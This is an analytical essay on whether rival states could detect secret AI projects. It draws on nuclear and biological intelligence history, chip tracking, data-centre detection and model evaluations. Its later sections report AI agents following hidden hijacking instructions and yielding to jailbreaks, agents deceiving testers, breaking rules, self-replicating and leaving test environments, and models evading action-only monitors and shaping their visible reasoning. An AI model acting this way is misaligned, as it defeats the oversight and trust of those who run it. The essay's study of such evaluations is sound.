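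This was mainly a failure of recognition. Analysts had long suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, and the country had told the UN Security Council in September 2009 that its experiments were succeeding. But the analysts did not know the plant's size or location. Hecker estimated that North Korea could rearrange the plant's machines to make up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. He was more worried that a similar plant might exist elsewhere and be just as hard to find.

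### Programs that nobody has found

Every study of detection leaves out the programs that nobody ever discovered, so any success rate calculated from known programs is likely to be too high. Argentina and North Korea revealed their own plants, and South Africa revealed its own bombs. If those governments had said nothing, the plants might have entered the record years later or never.

Allison and Herzog count four clear clandestine nuclear efforts that the international community has uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. They use the count to help estimate how often states make such efforts. But the count leaves out any efforts that were never detected, so there could have been four attempts, all of them found, or eight, of which only half were found.

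The same gap can make analysts look better at judging intentions than they were. If a government briefly explored building a bomb and left no records, an analyst who predicted restraint is wrongly credited with a correct forecast. Historians still disagree about what Argentina wanted, even though many of the documents are available.

There are reasons to doubt that large nuclear programs stay hidden for good. They employ thousands of people, governments fall, archives open, and a country that wants to deter its enemies eventually has to let them know it has a bomb. The undiscovered cases are more likely to be small, abandoned early or biological. The attention given to intelligence disasters also makes services look worse than they are, which counters the bias from undiscovered cases. But the historical record is thinnest for small, dual-use programs, and a good record of detecting big nuclear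 plants doesn't show that services can detect these.

### What an alarm is worth

Even a skilled service will raise many false alarms if real programs are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service examines 1,000 suspicious sites and that 5 percent of them, or 50, hide a weapons program. It raises an alarm at 80 percent of the real ones, which is 40 sites. It also raises one at 5 percent of the 950 harmless ones, or 47.5 on average. The chance that any given alarm is right is

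40 ÷ (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46 percent.

Finding more of the real programs barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the service caught 95 percent of them, only half of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent instead would raise that share to about 81 percent.

If a second, independent check with the same error rates agreed, the original 46 percent would rise to 93 percent. This is why inspectors were so valuable. A second service that relied on the same informant would not raise the figure.

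Time matters as much as accuracy. Imagine that a service has a 20 percent chance of detecting a program in each year that it runs. The chance of finding it within *n* years is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so

- within two years the service finds 36 percent of programs,
- within five years it finds 67 percent, and
- within ten years it finds 89 percent.

A rival service with a roughly 20 percent chance of detecting a secret project each year will probably catch a state that needs a decade to build a bomb, since its chance over ten years is about 89 percent. It will probably miss a project that finishes in two years. To find 89 percent of two-year projects, it would need roughly a 67 percent chance each year.

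In practice, the odds of detection usually rise as a program hires people and puts up buildings, and they vary enormously between targets. A service with a steady 20 percent chance a year would miss a program for fifteen and a half years only about 3 percent of the time. Western intelligence may have been very unlucky with the Soviet biological program, but more likely its yearly chance of recognising the program was far below 20 percent.

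### Whether AI tools will favour hiders or seekers

States that want to hide a nuclear program could use AI to design parts, plan purchases and replace some of the experts they would otherwise have to recruit. Those trying to find the program can use AI to search satellite images and trade records. The organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning to tell earthquakes from explosions.

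Allison and Herzog simulated the contest between detection and concealment, giving detection a starting score of 50 and concealment a score of 20. The concealment score then rises smoothly as AI and other commercial technology advance, while the detection score rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade their methods after a crisis. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a secret program, which never falls below 10 percent. In the simulation, states attempt a secret program about once every twenty years, and in some runs they try up to four times as often once hiding becomes easy.

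The results give the chance that at least one secret weapons program escapes detection over ten years.

| How fast concealment technology initially doubles | Ordinary detection upgrades | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts when hiding is easy | Large upgrades, more attempts when hiding is easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Every 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
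| Every 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early spending on detection nearly removes the risk if concealment improves slowly, but does little if concealment improves very fast. In that case, the two researchers think governments would do better to control the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

The model is presented as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast, and its result depends heavily on its settings. Concealment can rise to 120 points, while detection reaches only 82 even with the large upgrades, so hiders who improve quickly enough are bound to win. A model in which inspectors' software improved as smoothly as everyone else's could give a different result. The assumption that governments adopt new methods slowly has decent historical support, since inspectors got much stronger powers only after the shock of Iraq in 1991, but the pattern may not hold.

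The simulation treats detection as a single score, so it can't show which kinds of intelligence would suffer. Thomas Mulligan, a former CIA officer now at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, focuses on human sources. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, he argues that AI will make spies both harder to run and more valuable.

Informants will be harder to run because security services can use AI to search camera footage, recognise faces and pick out a suspicious meeting long after it happened. Until now, following a trained intelligence officer has taken teams of people and a lot of waiting, which few countries could manage regularly. Informants will also find it easier to lie, because they can use a language model to generate plausible names, documents and photographs, and to keep their story consistent from one meeting to the next.

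Mulligan expects human sources to gain value because good technical intelligence will become cheap enough for everyone, and because rivals will flood it with fakes. He imagines a country that generates ten false phone calls for every real one. A service that intercepted them all couldn't tell which were real, but an insider could. He also thinks many people who work on AI feel conflicted about it, and that some might talk to a foreign service because they worry about the dangers.

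His argument is about the value of each source, and he accepts that there may be fewer of them. A source can be extremely valuable because almost nobody can recruit one any more, and that scarcity would hurt seekers. The false reports also make alarms less reliable. In the example of the 1,000 sites, doubling the false-alarm rate from 5 to 10 percent would cut the chance that an alarm is right from 46 to 30 percent, even if the service found just as many real programs.

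AI probably helps intelligence services most in finding large physical sites, because software can search far more images than human analysts can. It seems more likely to help those hiding small, dual-use work, where detection has depended on human sources. Pasechnik's institute needed hundreds of staff, any of whom might have talked. A program that replaced most of them with AI would have far fewer potential defectors.

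## Whether a rival could find a hidden AI project

Companies that build frontier AI mostly publicise where their new data centres are, because they want investors and customers to know about them. By mid-2024 China had built or announced more than 250 AI data centres, according to a report described by George Washington University. A government could hide a project inside one of these known sites, and a rival would then have to work out what the site was being used for. The government could also put the chips at a new, undisclosed site. A rival's chance of finding that site depends mainly on how many chips are there.

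### What a large project gives off

Researchers measure the size of an AI project in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Nvidia sells H100s in servers of eight and rates each server at 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 chips need

100,000 ÷ 8 × 10.2 = 127,500 kilowatts,

or about 130 megawatts. More than 100,000 American homes could run on that, and cooling the chips takes extra power. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of through large machinery outdoors or on the roof.

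Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list other traces that an intelligence service could look for. Satellites can photograph the construction of a data centre and its power supply. Infrared cameras may show that a building stays at nearly the same temperature all day because its chips run constantly. The chips and equipment cost so much that the payments may leave a trail. Only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to design and make its chips, so a service can also track where they take jobs. The report on China's data centres found a steep rise in the Chinese government's recruitment of AI scientists in the United States.

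Most of these traces are ambiguous. A satellite picture is unlikely to show whether a data centre is for AI, and analysts may struggle to tell a data centre from a factory. A state can also generate its own electricity, and Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough to power 100,000 chips.

The traces also shrink as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing a chip does per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing would need only a quarter of the power after three years, so the 130-megawatt project would need about 32 megawatts. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed.

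Purchases leave more specific records. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and its prosecutors have charged people with smuggling them. In messages from one court file, an alleged smuggler told a partner to delete every mention of China and assured him that "no one can hold it as evidence against us" (Fortune, 2026).

C4ADS (2026), an American research group that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and other sources, rather than court files, to find that universities and research institutes in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million within about six months. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the price the universities and institutes paid, roughly $30,000 a chip, the purchases and shipments together amount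 to only about 500 chips.

### How many chips nobody can place

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers brought AI chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the middle estimate, even though the American government has banned the trade and is actively prosecuting it.

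*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, July 2026) looks at the same problem for the whole world. It uses an earlier count by Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in existence to the company that owned them. Epoch AI assigned 1.12 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving something like a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster (a group of chips that work together).

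The limit is loose because it relies on a judgement about how many more chips someone could trace. Without that judgement, the limit would be 4.5 million. But a million chips would be hard to hide in one place, because a million H100s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. A government with that many untraced chips would probably have to divide them among many sites.

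A rival also can't locate a chip just by knowing who owns it. Epoch AI has used building permits, company documents and satellite images to locate data centres that hold about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips. Epoch AI looked only for the largest data centres, so a government with more staff and better satellites could find more.

### What each size of facility looks like from outside

Cooling equipment is the best clue from above. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four sizes of facility, assuming that nobody is trying to hide them.

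| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Electricity use | Can outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Over 100 MW | Very large plant | Comparable to the biggest industrial sites | Yes |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | Similar to some factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines | Mostly, by satellite |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | The same chillers as on hospitals and hotels | Similar to a hotel or cold store | Much harder |
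| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air conditioning; everything fits in a 12-metre container | Similar to millions of businesses | Not from its appearance |

A facility with 10,000 chips needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

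The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, reached similar conclusions in its draft treaty for doing so, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say there that a data centre with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and think the search starts to become quite difficult below 100. They expect that governments could locate the large ones within days or weeks, whereas most secret weapons programs went unrecognised for years.

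The evidence behind the 10,000-chip mark is thin. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open-source project, Joshua Clymer's software for spotting data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. A test on known data centres can't show how many ordinary buildings the software would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country, where real targets are rare. Intelligence agencies may do better than any published method, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

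A facility is harder to find if its owner is hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They say they have not studied concealment closely and that the uncertainty is large.

### What a state can do without permission

Apart from satellites, most ways of finding a building depend on access:

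- Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, but the target state can close its airspace.
- Electricity records would show a building that uses far too much power for its apparent purpose, but only the local utility has them.
- Sensors that pick up vibration or noise can help with underground sites, but someone has to place them nearby. They are useful for checking a suspected site and not for searching a country.

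A rival can collect signals intelligence without permission, but it may not help much. The heaviest data traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the building, where an outside listener can't pick it up.

A service working alone therefore has satellites, trade records, hacking and spies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation working paper, lists national intelligence among six possible ways to check an AI agreement. It says a state may be able to use this method without anyone's consent, but calls its effectiveness unclear and says third parties would find the results hard to verify. It classes satellite images as a less robust supplement to the main methods.

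### Searching through the power grid

Developers can also train a model across many small sites connected by the internet, leaving no large building to find. Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (November 2026) examines whether inspectors in the United States could find such a network from its electricity use.

The smallest site he considered was a group of 16 H100s, the largest that an owner could keep unregistered under MIRI's draft treaty. With cooling, it draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 homes use. A house that used so much power would be conspicuous. So would most businesses, which normally use less electricity at night. But meter readings alone can't reveal a group of chips that shares a meter with a much larger customer, so inspectors would have to visit.

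The number of sites depends on the size of the training run, measured in arithmetic operations. Under Parshall's assumptions, one H100 chip performs about 5 × 10²² operations in two years, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 2,000 chips, or 125 sites with 16 chips each. Training over the internet is less efficient, which raises the number to about 130 sites.

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough electricity to mask one of these groups. If inspectors choose sites at random, each visit has a 130 in 235,000 chance of finding one. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, they need *n* visits, where

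(1 − 130 ÷ 235,000)ⁿ = 0.05.

This gives *n* ≈ 5,400, or about 2,700 visits a year for two years. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage that many.

Other assumptions raise the number of visits needed. A run one-tenth the size needs only 13 sites, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year to catch one of them. If Parshall widens the range of places where a small group might be, the totals rise to about 6,700 visits a year for the larger run and 40,000 for the smaller. These figures assume that inspectors always find the chips when they visit the right site. If they missed the chips half the time, they would need about twice as many visits.

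Finishing sooner wouldn't help the people running the network much. To do the same work in half the time, they would need twice as many sites, so inspectors would need half as many visits in total, or about the same number per year. By contrast, if a spy service has a fixed chance of success each year, a fast project can finish before the service finds it.

Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in the Canadian province of British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at some 4,000 sites. The utility found the theft by comparing the power going into each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and cut it by more than 80 percent.

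But British Columbia's utility was searching its own network, and Parshall likewise assumes that the inspectors can trust the meters. He was mainly thinking of private groups hiding from their own government. A government hiding a project controls the utilities and can refuse entry to any building. He also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

Only an agreement could give a foreign rival this kind of access. MIRI's draft treaty would let the United States and China demand inspections of each other's suspected sites. No such treaty exists, and a spy service acting alone can't visit 2,700 foreign businesses a year.

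### How much computing China could hide under a treaty

*AI 2040*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group known for its earlier scenario "AI 2027", tries to estimate how much even a treaty would miss. It describes in detail how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down under a proposal called Plan A. Both governments would control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit.

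The group also estimated that a competent Chinese effort that began one year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The group thinks there is a one in five chance that the true figure is outside this range.

The estimate assumes that the United States also does its part competently, which would require tracing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most advanced chips. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives a single figure of 98.5 percent for the share of existing chips found, leaving 1.5 percent hidden. Without a treaty the United States would have no auditors in China, so the hidden share could be much larger.

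Even a small percentage can be a lot of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range comes to

0.001 × 200 million = 200,000 and
0.014 × 200 million = 2.8 million.

Even the lower figure is twice the size of a data centre that analysts now call easy to find. The AI Futures Project expects China to get away with this partly because the evidence has to be unambiguous. The United States might know that chips were missing, or even suspect a particular place, and still be unable to prove that a hidden project existed.

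The group nevertheless thinks the hidden project would be slow, because the legal projects would have perhaps a hundred times as much computing power or more. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a project with 1.5 percent of the world's chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors faster and faster, and this would leave time to find it. But the calculation assumes the hidden project won't get much better training methods, and several readers of the plan objected that researchers may well discover such methods and publish them. A few hundred thousand chips might then be plenty to reach an intelligence explosion.

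Other readers thought the group was too worried. One put the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at more than 70 percent, and argued that both governments would know this and not try to hide one. He also believed that most chips fail after about five years, so a project that couldn't buy replacements would eventually run out of working chips. The group says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and that it remains very uncertain.

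Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by another research group, is more concerned with speed. Plan A would let the world's computing grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would have taken a year at the start would take

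365 ÷ 5² ≈ 15 days

by 2033, and less than a day by 2040. A government that broke the agreement in its declared data centres might therefore be finished before anyone had confirmed the violation. Forethought also doubts that monitoring could be highly reliable if the cheating side had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in it.

This objection mostly concerns chips that the other side knows about, but it also matters for hidden ones, because a search that takes weeks is fast enough to stop a ten-year project but too late to stop one that needs only two weeks.

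### Why several authors would rather track chips

Scher and Thiergart consider rogue data centres difficult to find, so they recommend tracking AI chips instead. Very few companies can make these chips, whereas anyone with enough money can put up a plain building to house them. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced ones. Three firms, two of them South Korean, produce the fast memory these chips need, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

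Governments could register each new chip at the factory and track it through packaging and delivery to its data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would still work if a dangerous project needed far fewer chips, because inspectors would count them one by one. Searching for buildings, by contrast, becomes less effective as the buildings get smaller. If every new chip were registered, governments would need to search only once, for chips made before the agreement began.

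The smuggling figures show only that tracking fails under today's rules, which restrict who may buy a chip but don't require anyone to report where it goes afterwards. A register would make a missing chip noticeable, although it wouldn't show where the chip had gone.

A larger difficulty is that each rival can see only part of the chip supply. The United States can demand sales records from Nvidia, but it can't audit the chips that Huawei designs and SMIC manufactures in China. China is probably in a worse position, because American companies design and own most of the world's frontier chips, and Nvidia has no reason to show Beijing its customer list. The two governments are also the best placed to hide a project. A participant in the online discussion of Plan A pointed out that both could probably assemble more computing in secret than any outsider could.

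### What insiders add

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a scattered network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The network's organisers could never be sure that every technician would keep quiet, especially if a treaty protected and rewarded whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They agree that whistleblower programs are simple and that governments could start them soon, but say the results would depend on how many people were involved and how loyal they were.

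Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological program, had at least 30,000 employees and was about fifteen years old when Pasechnik defected, which works out to one defector per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, an AI project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1 percent chance of producing a defector in two years. The real chance is probably higher, because many Biopreparat employees made ordinary medicines and had no secret to reveal, and Soviet citizens could rarely travel. AI researchers are used to changing employers and meeting colleagues abroad, though a government could forbid both.

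A smaller project also has fewer insiders. MIRI's figure of tens of thousands of sites is for a very large training run. For the smaller run of about 130 sites, Parshall estimates that each site would need roughly one repair visit a year, so one or two full-time technicians might be enough for all of them. Electricians, internet installers and building staff would also see the equipment, and some of them might wonder why it was there.

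## Whether a rival could tell that an AI project is dangerous

A government that builds a secret weapon has to hide the whole program, and a rival that recognises the program usually knows at once why it is dangerous. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, by contrast, openly advertise the advanced AI systems they are building. A rival knows much less about whether the people in charge are taking reckless risks, or what their models would do with more power or less supervision, and it could not learn either just by locating the country's data centres.

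| What a rival would want to know | Best source | Why it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do, and how easily users get past its safeguards | Testing the model | The developer may have a stronger model it has not released |
| What the developer's own safety tests found | Published reports, insiders, hacking | Companies choose what to publish |
| Which precautions managers skipped | Insiders, stolen messages | Few people may know, and they may disagree |
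| What an unreleased model can do | Insiders, a stolen copy | Outsiders can't test a model they can't run |
| Whether a model has aims its developers did not intend | Long testing with full access | Nobody has a reliable test |

### Testing the models a rival releases

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run the model on their own computers. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release strong models this way. American officials can therefore examine much of China's AI without spies or permission.

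The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In September 2025 it published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. In software engineering and hacking, it solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

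CAISI's security tests were more relevant to danger. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, to make it abandon its user's task. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safety training. When it was used, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

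Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". President Trump's AI policy had required CAISI to test Chinese models, and CAISI also measured how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Readers in Beijing therefore had reason to discount the findings. But anyone could download the models and repeat much of the work, which was impossible with the secret American evidence about Sverdlovsk.

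Later evaluations were more careful about method. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable Chinese model at its release. By the following spring DeepSeek V4 Pro had overtaken it. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with other models using a technique that examiners use to compare students. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

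1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates θ from results across many benchmarks and converts it to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The difference multiplies the odds by

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14,

so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI corrected this flattering estimate with independent tests that put the model about eight months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained its model on their answers. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which did not fit Lutnick's message.

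For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it on their own servers, so its Chinese developer, Z.ai, could not watch or interfere. They reproduced two of the company's published scores to check that they had set it up correctly. Z.ai had published no results on hacking ability, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused on ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on software. It also reported that none of the public hijacking attacks it tried worked on the model, a result that a tester who only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had reason to leave out.

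Testing is harder before a developer releases the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights later that month. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American body, CAISI, ran only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On average, K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the strongest American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

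Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for top American models that the study did not name. Once K3's weights were released, a sceptical reader could rerun its tests, but the American scores were harder to check because the testers had used versions of those models with some safeguards switched off.

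Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in its own evaluation that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Private companies tested it too. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, but their finding is consistent with the other evaluations.

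Governments published assessments of Kimi K3 about one week after its release and of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. Recognising a secret weapons program usually took years. When a developer releases a model with open weights, rivals can quickly find out what it does and check each other's results.

### Testing in the other direction

China has less access to American models, because the leading American companies keep their best ones on their own servers. But Chinese researchers have tested American open-weight models. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 and on Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and told them to copy themselves. The Llama agent made a working separate copy in half of the trials and the Qwen agent in 90 percent. The title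 sounds more alarming than the result, since copying files that an agent can already reach is not very difficult. Still, a Chinese university published a warning about an American model, along with a more serious warning about a Chinese one.

A Chinese agency could also send test questions to closed American models through ordinary accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect the outputs of American models. A government tester could presumably do the same, but it would see only what the company's filters let through, and the company might notice the pattern and close the accounts.

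### What these tests miss

Most government tests measure how much a model could help a criminal, and how easily. These tests are useful for judging whether a developer was reckless to release the model, but they reveal much less about whether it is misaligned.

Some outside testers have come closer to answering that question. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce computer code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so. It got the right answers by breaking the rules, so a tester who recorded only the answers would have missed the problem. Reuters also counted at least 20 studies in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. It found no evidence that any of the agents had escaped their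 operators' control.

*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes a run of incidents in which American AI agents left their test environments and hacked outside systems. These are early examples of the behaviour that a rival intelligence service is supposed to expose. The public learned about them from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent security researchers.

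A model may also behave better when it can tell that someone is testing it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that models are increasingly aware of tests and that researchers lack methods that hold up against this. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. A single deception shows that a model can deceive its testers. A clean result is weaker evidence, because even a hundred honest answers don't rule out deception in a situation the testers failed to imagine.

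Tests of released models also necessarily come late. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, but let only selected defenders of computer systems use it, so no Chinese agency could download it. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it. If that model helps design its successor, the most dangerous period may come before any outsider can try the model.

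### What insiders can report

Employees can report things that no test of a public model would reveal, such as a cancelled safety review. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

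The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak says that the complaint was about how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

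Outsiders have no good way to decide between these accounts. Both sides agree that there was a dispute over sensitive information, which would interest a foreign intelligence officer, since such officers try to recruit unhappy employees with access to secrets. But the officer would learn little from the newspapers about whether any particular model was dangerous. Even someone inside the company might have trouble judging whether a colleague's warning was right.

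A researcher willing to speak to METR may be unwilling to speak to China. Talking to an outside evaluator can be part of the job, while passing secrets to a foreign government is a crime that most people would regard as a betrayal. Some Manhattan Project physicists passed secrets anyway, and Mulligan thinks some worried AI researchers might too. Scher suggests making it easier to report secret projects by offering anonymous channels, rewards and asylum for the whistleblower's family. His model for the rewards is the US securities regulator's program, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

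American AI companies may be easier for a rival to infiltrate than Chinese ones. In a 2025 article in the magazine AI Frontiers, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that security at American companies is shockingly lax, while Chinese companies are probably much harder to infiltrate because the state can watch its citizens more freely. The United States can still test China's best public models, but neither country can closely observe both the other's models and the people running its projects.

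### Dangers the developer has not found

Vladimir Pasechnik knew what his institute was making and could tell the British. But if an AI company has not noticed that its system is misaligned, nobody there can report it, so a rival would have to discover the misalignment for itself.

Here is how much that matters, with invented numbers. Suppose that a model has a dangerous flaw and the developer has a 40 percent chance of finding it. If a rival service has a 50 percent chance of obtaining whatever the developer finds, it learns about the flaw with probability

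0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Perfect spying would raise this only to 0.4. Now suppose that the spying stays as it was but the rival also gets a copy of the model, and its own testers have a 30 percent chance of finding a flaw that the developer missed. That adds

0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18,

for a total of 0.38. In this example a copy of the model is worth nearly as much as reading every document in the company. But a service that steals the model gives its own government a frontier system, which may bring that government closer to building something dangerous, as spying on the American bomb did for Moscow.

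Developers' chances of finding such flaws may be falling. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of bad intentions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

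The models in the escape tests were following instructions, so the results are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would choose to do. The results still matter to a foreign observer because an outsider usually sees a model's actions but not its reasoning, and the institute found that actions alone are becoming a less reliable guide.

During a routine hacking evaluation, UK AISI was surprised to discover that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A foreign service with a few stolen emails would be in a far worse position to notice such behaviour than specialists running their own test.

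### The case for deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is more hopeful about what rivals can see. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that whoever first controls superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could dominate all other states. No great power would accept this, so each would watch the others and sabotage any project that seemed close to succeeding. States might begin with cyberattacks on data centres and go as far as missile strikes.

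The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that expects sabotage should be less willing to race. The idea depends on rivals recognising the right project at the right time. Public outcry isn't necessary, because a state could act on secret intelligence without revealing it.

Arnold makes that the centre of his objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He gives four reasons to doubt that rivals can see well enough:

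- Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but progress may come from better algorithms or better use of data.
- A project could make a sudden advance before anyone abroad had gathered and understood the evidence.
- A dozen or more laboratories, many with several sites, give an intelligence service too much to watch.
- Spying can itself raise tensions, and a spy who is checking on a project can also steal its methods.

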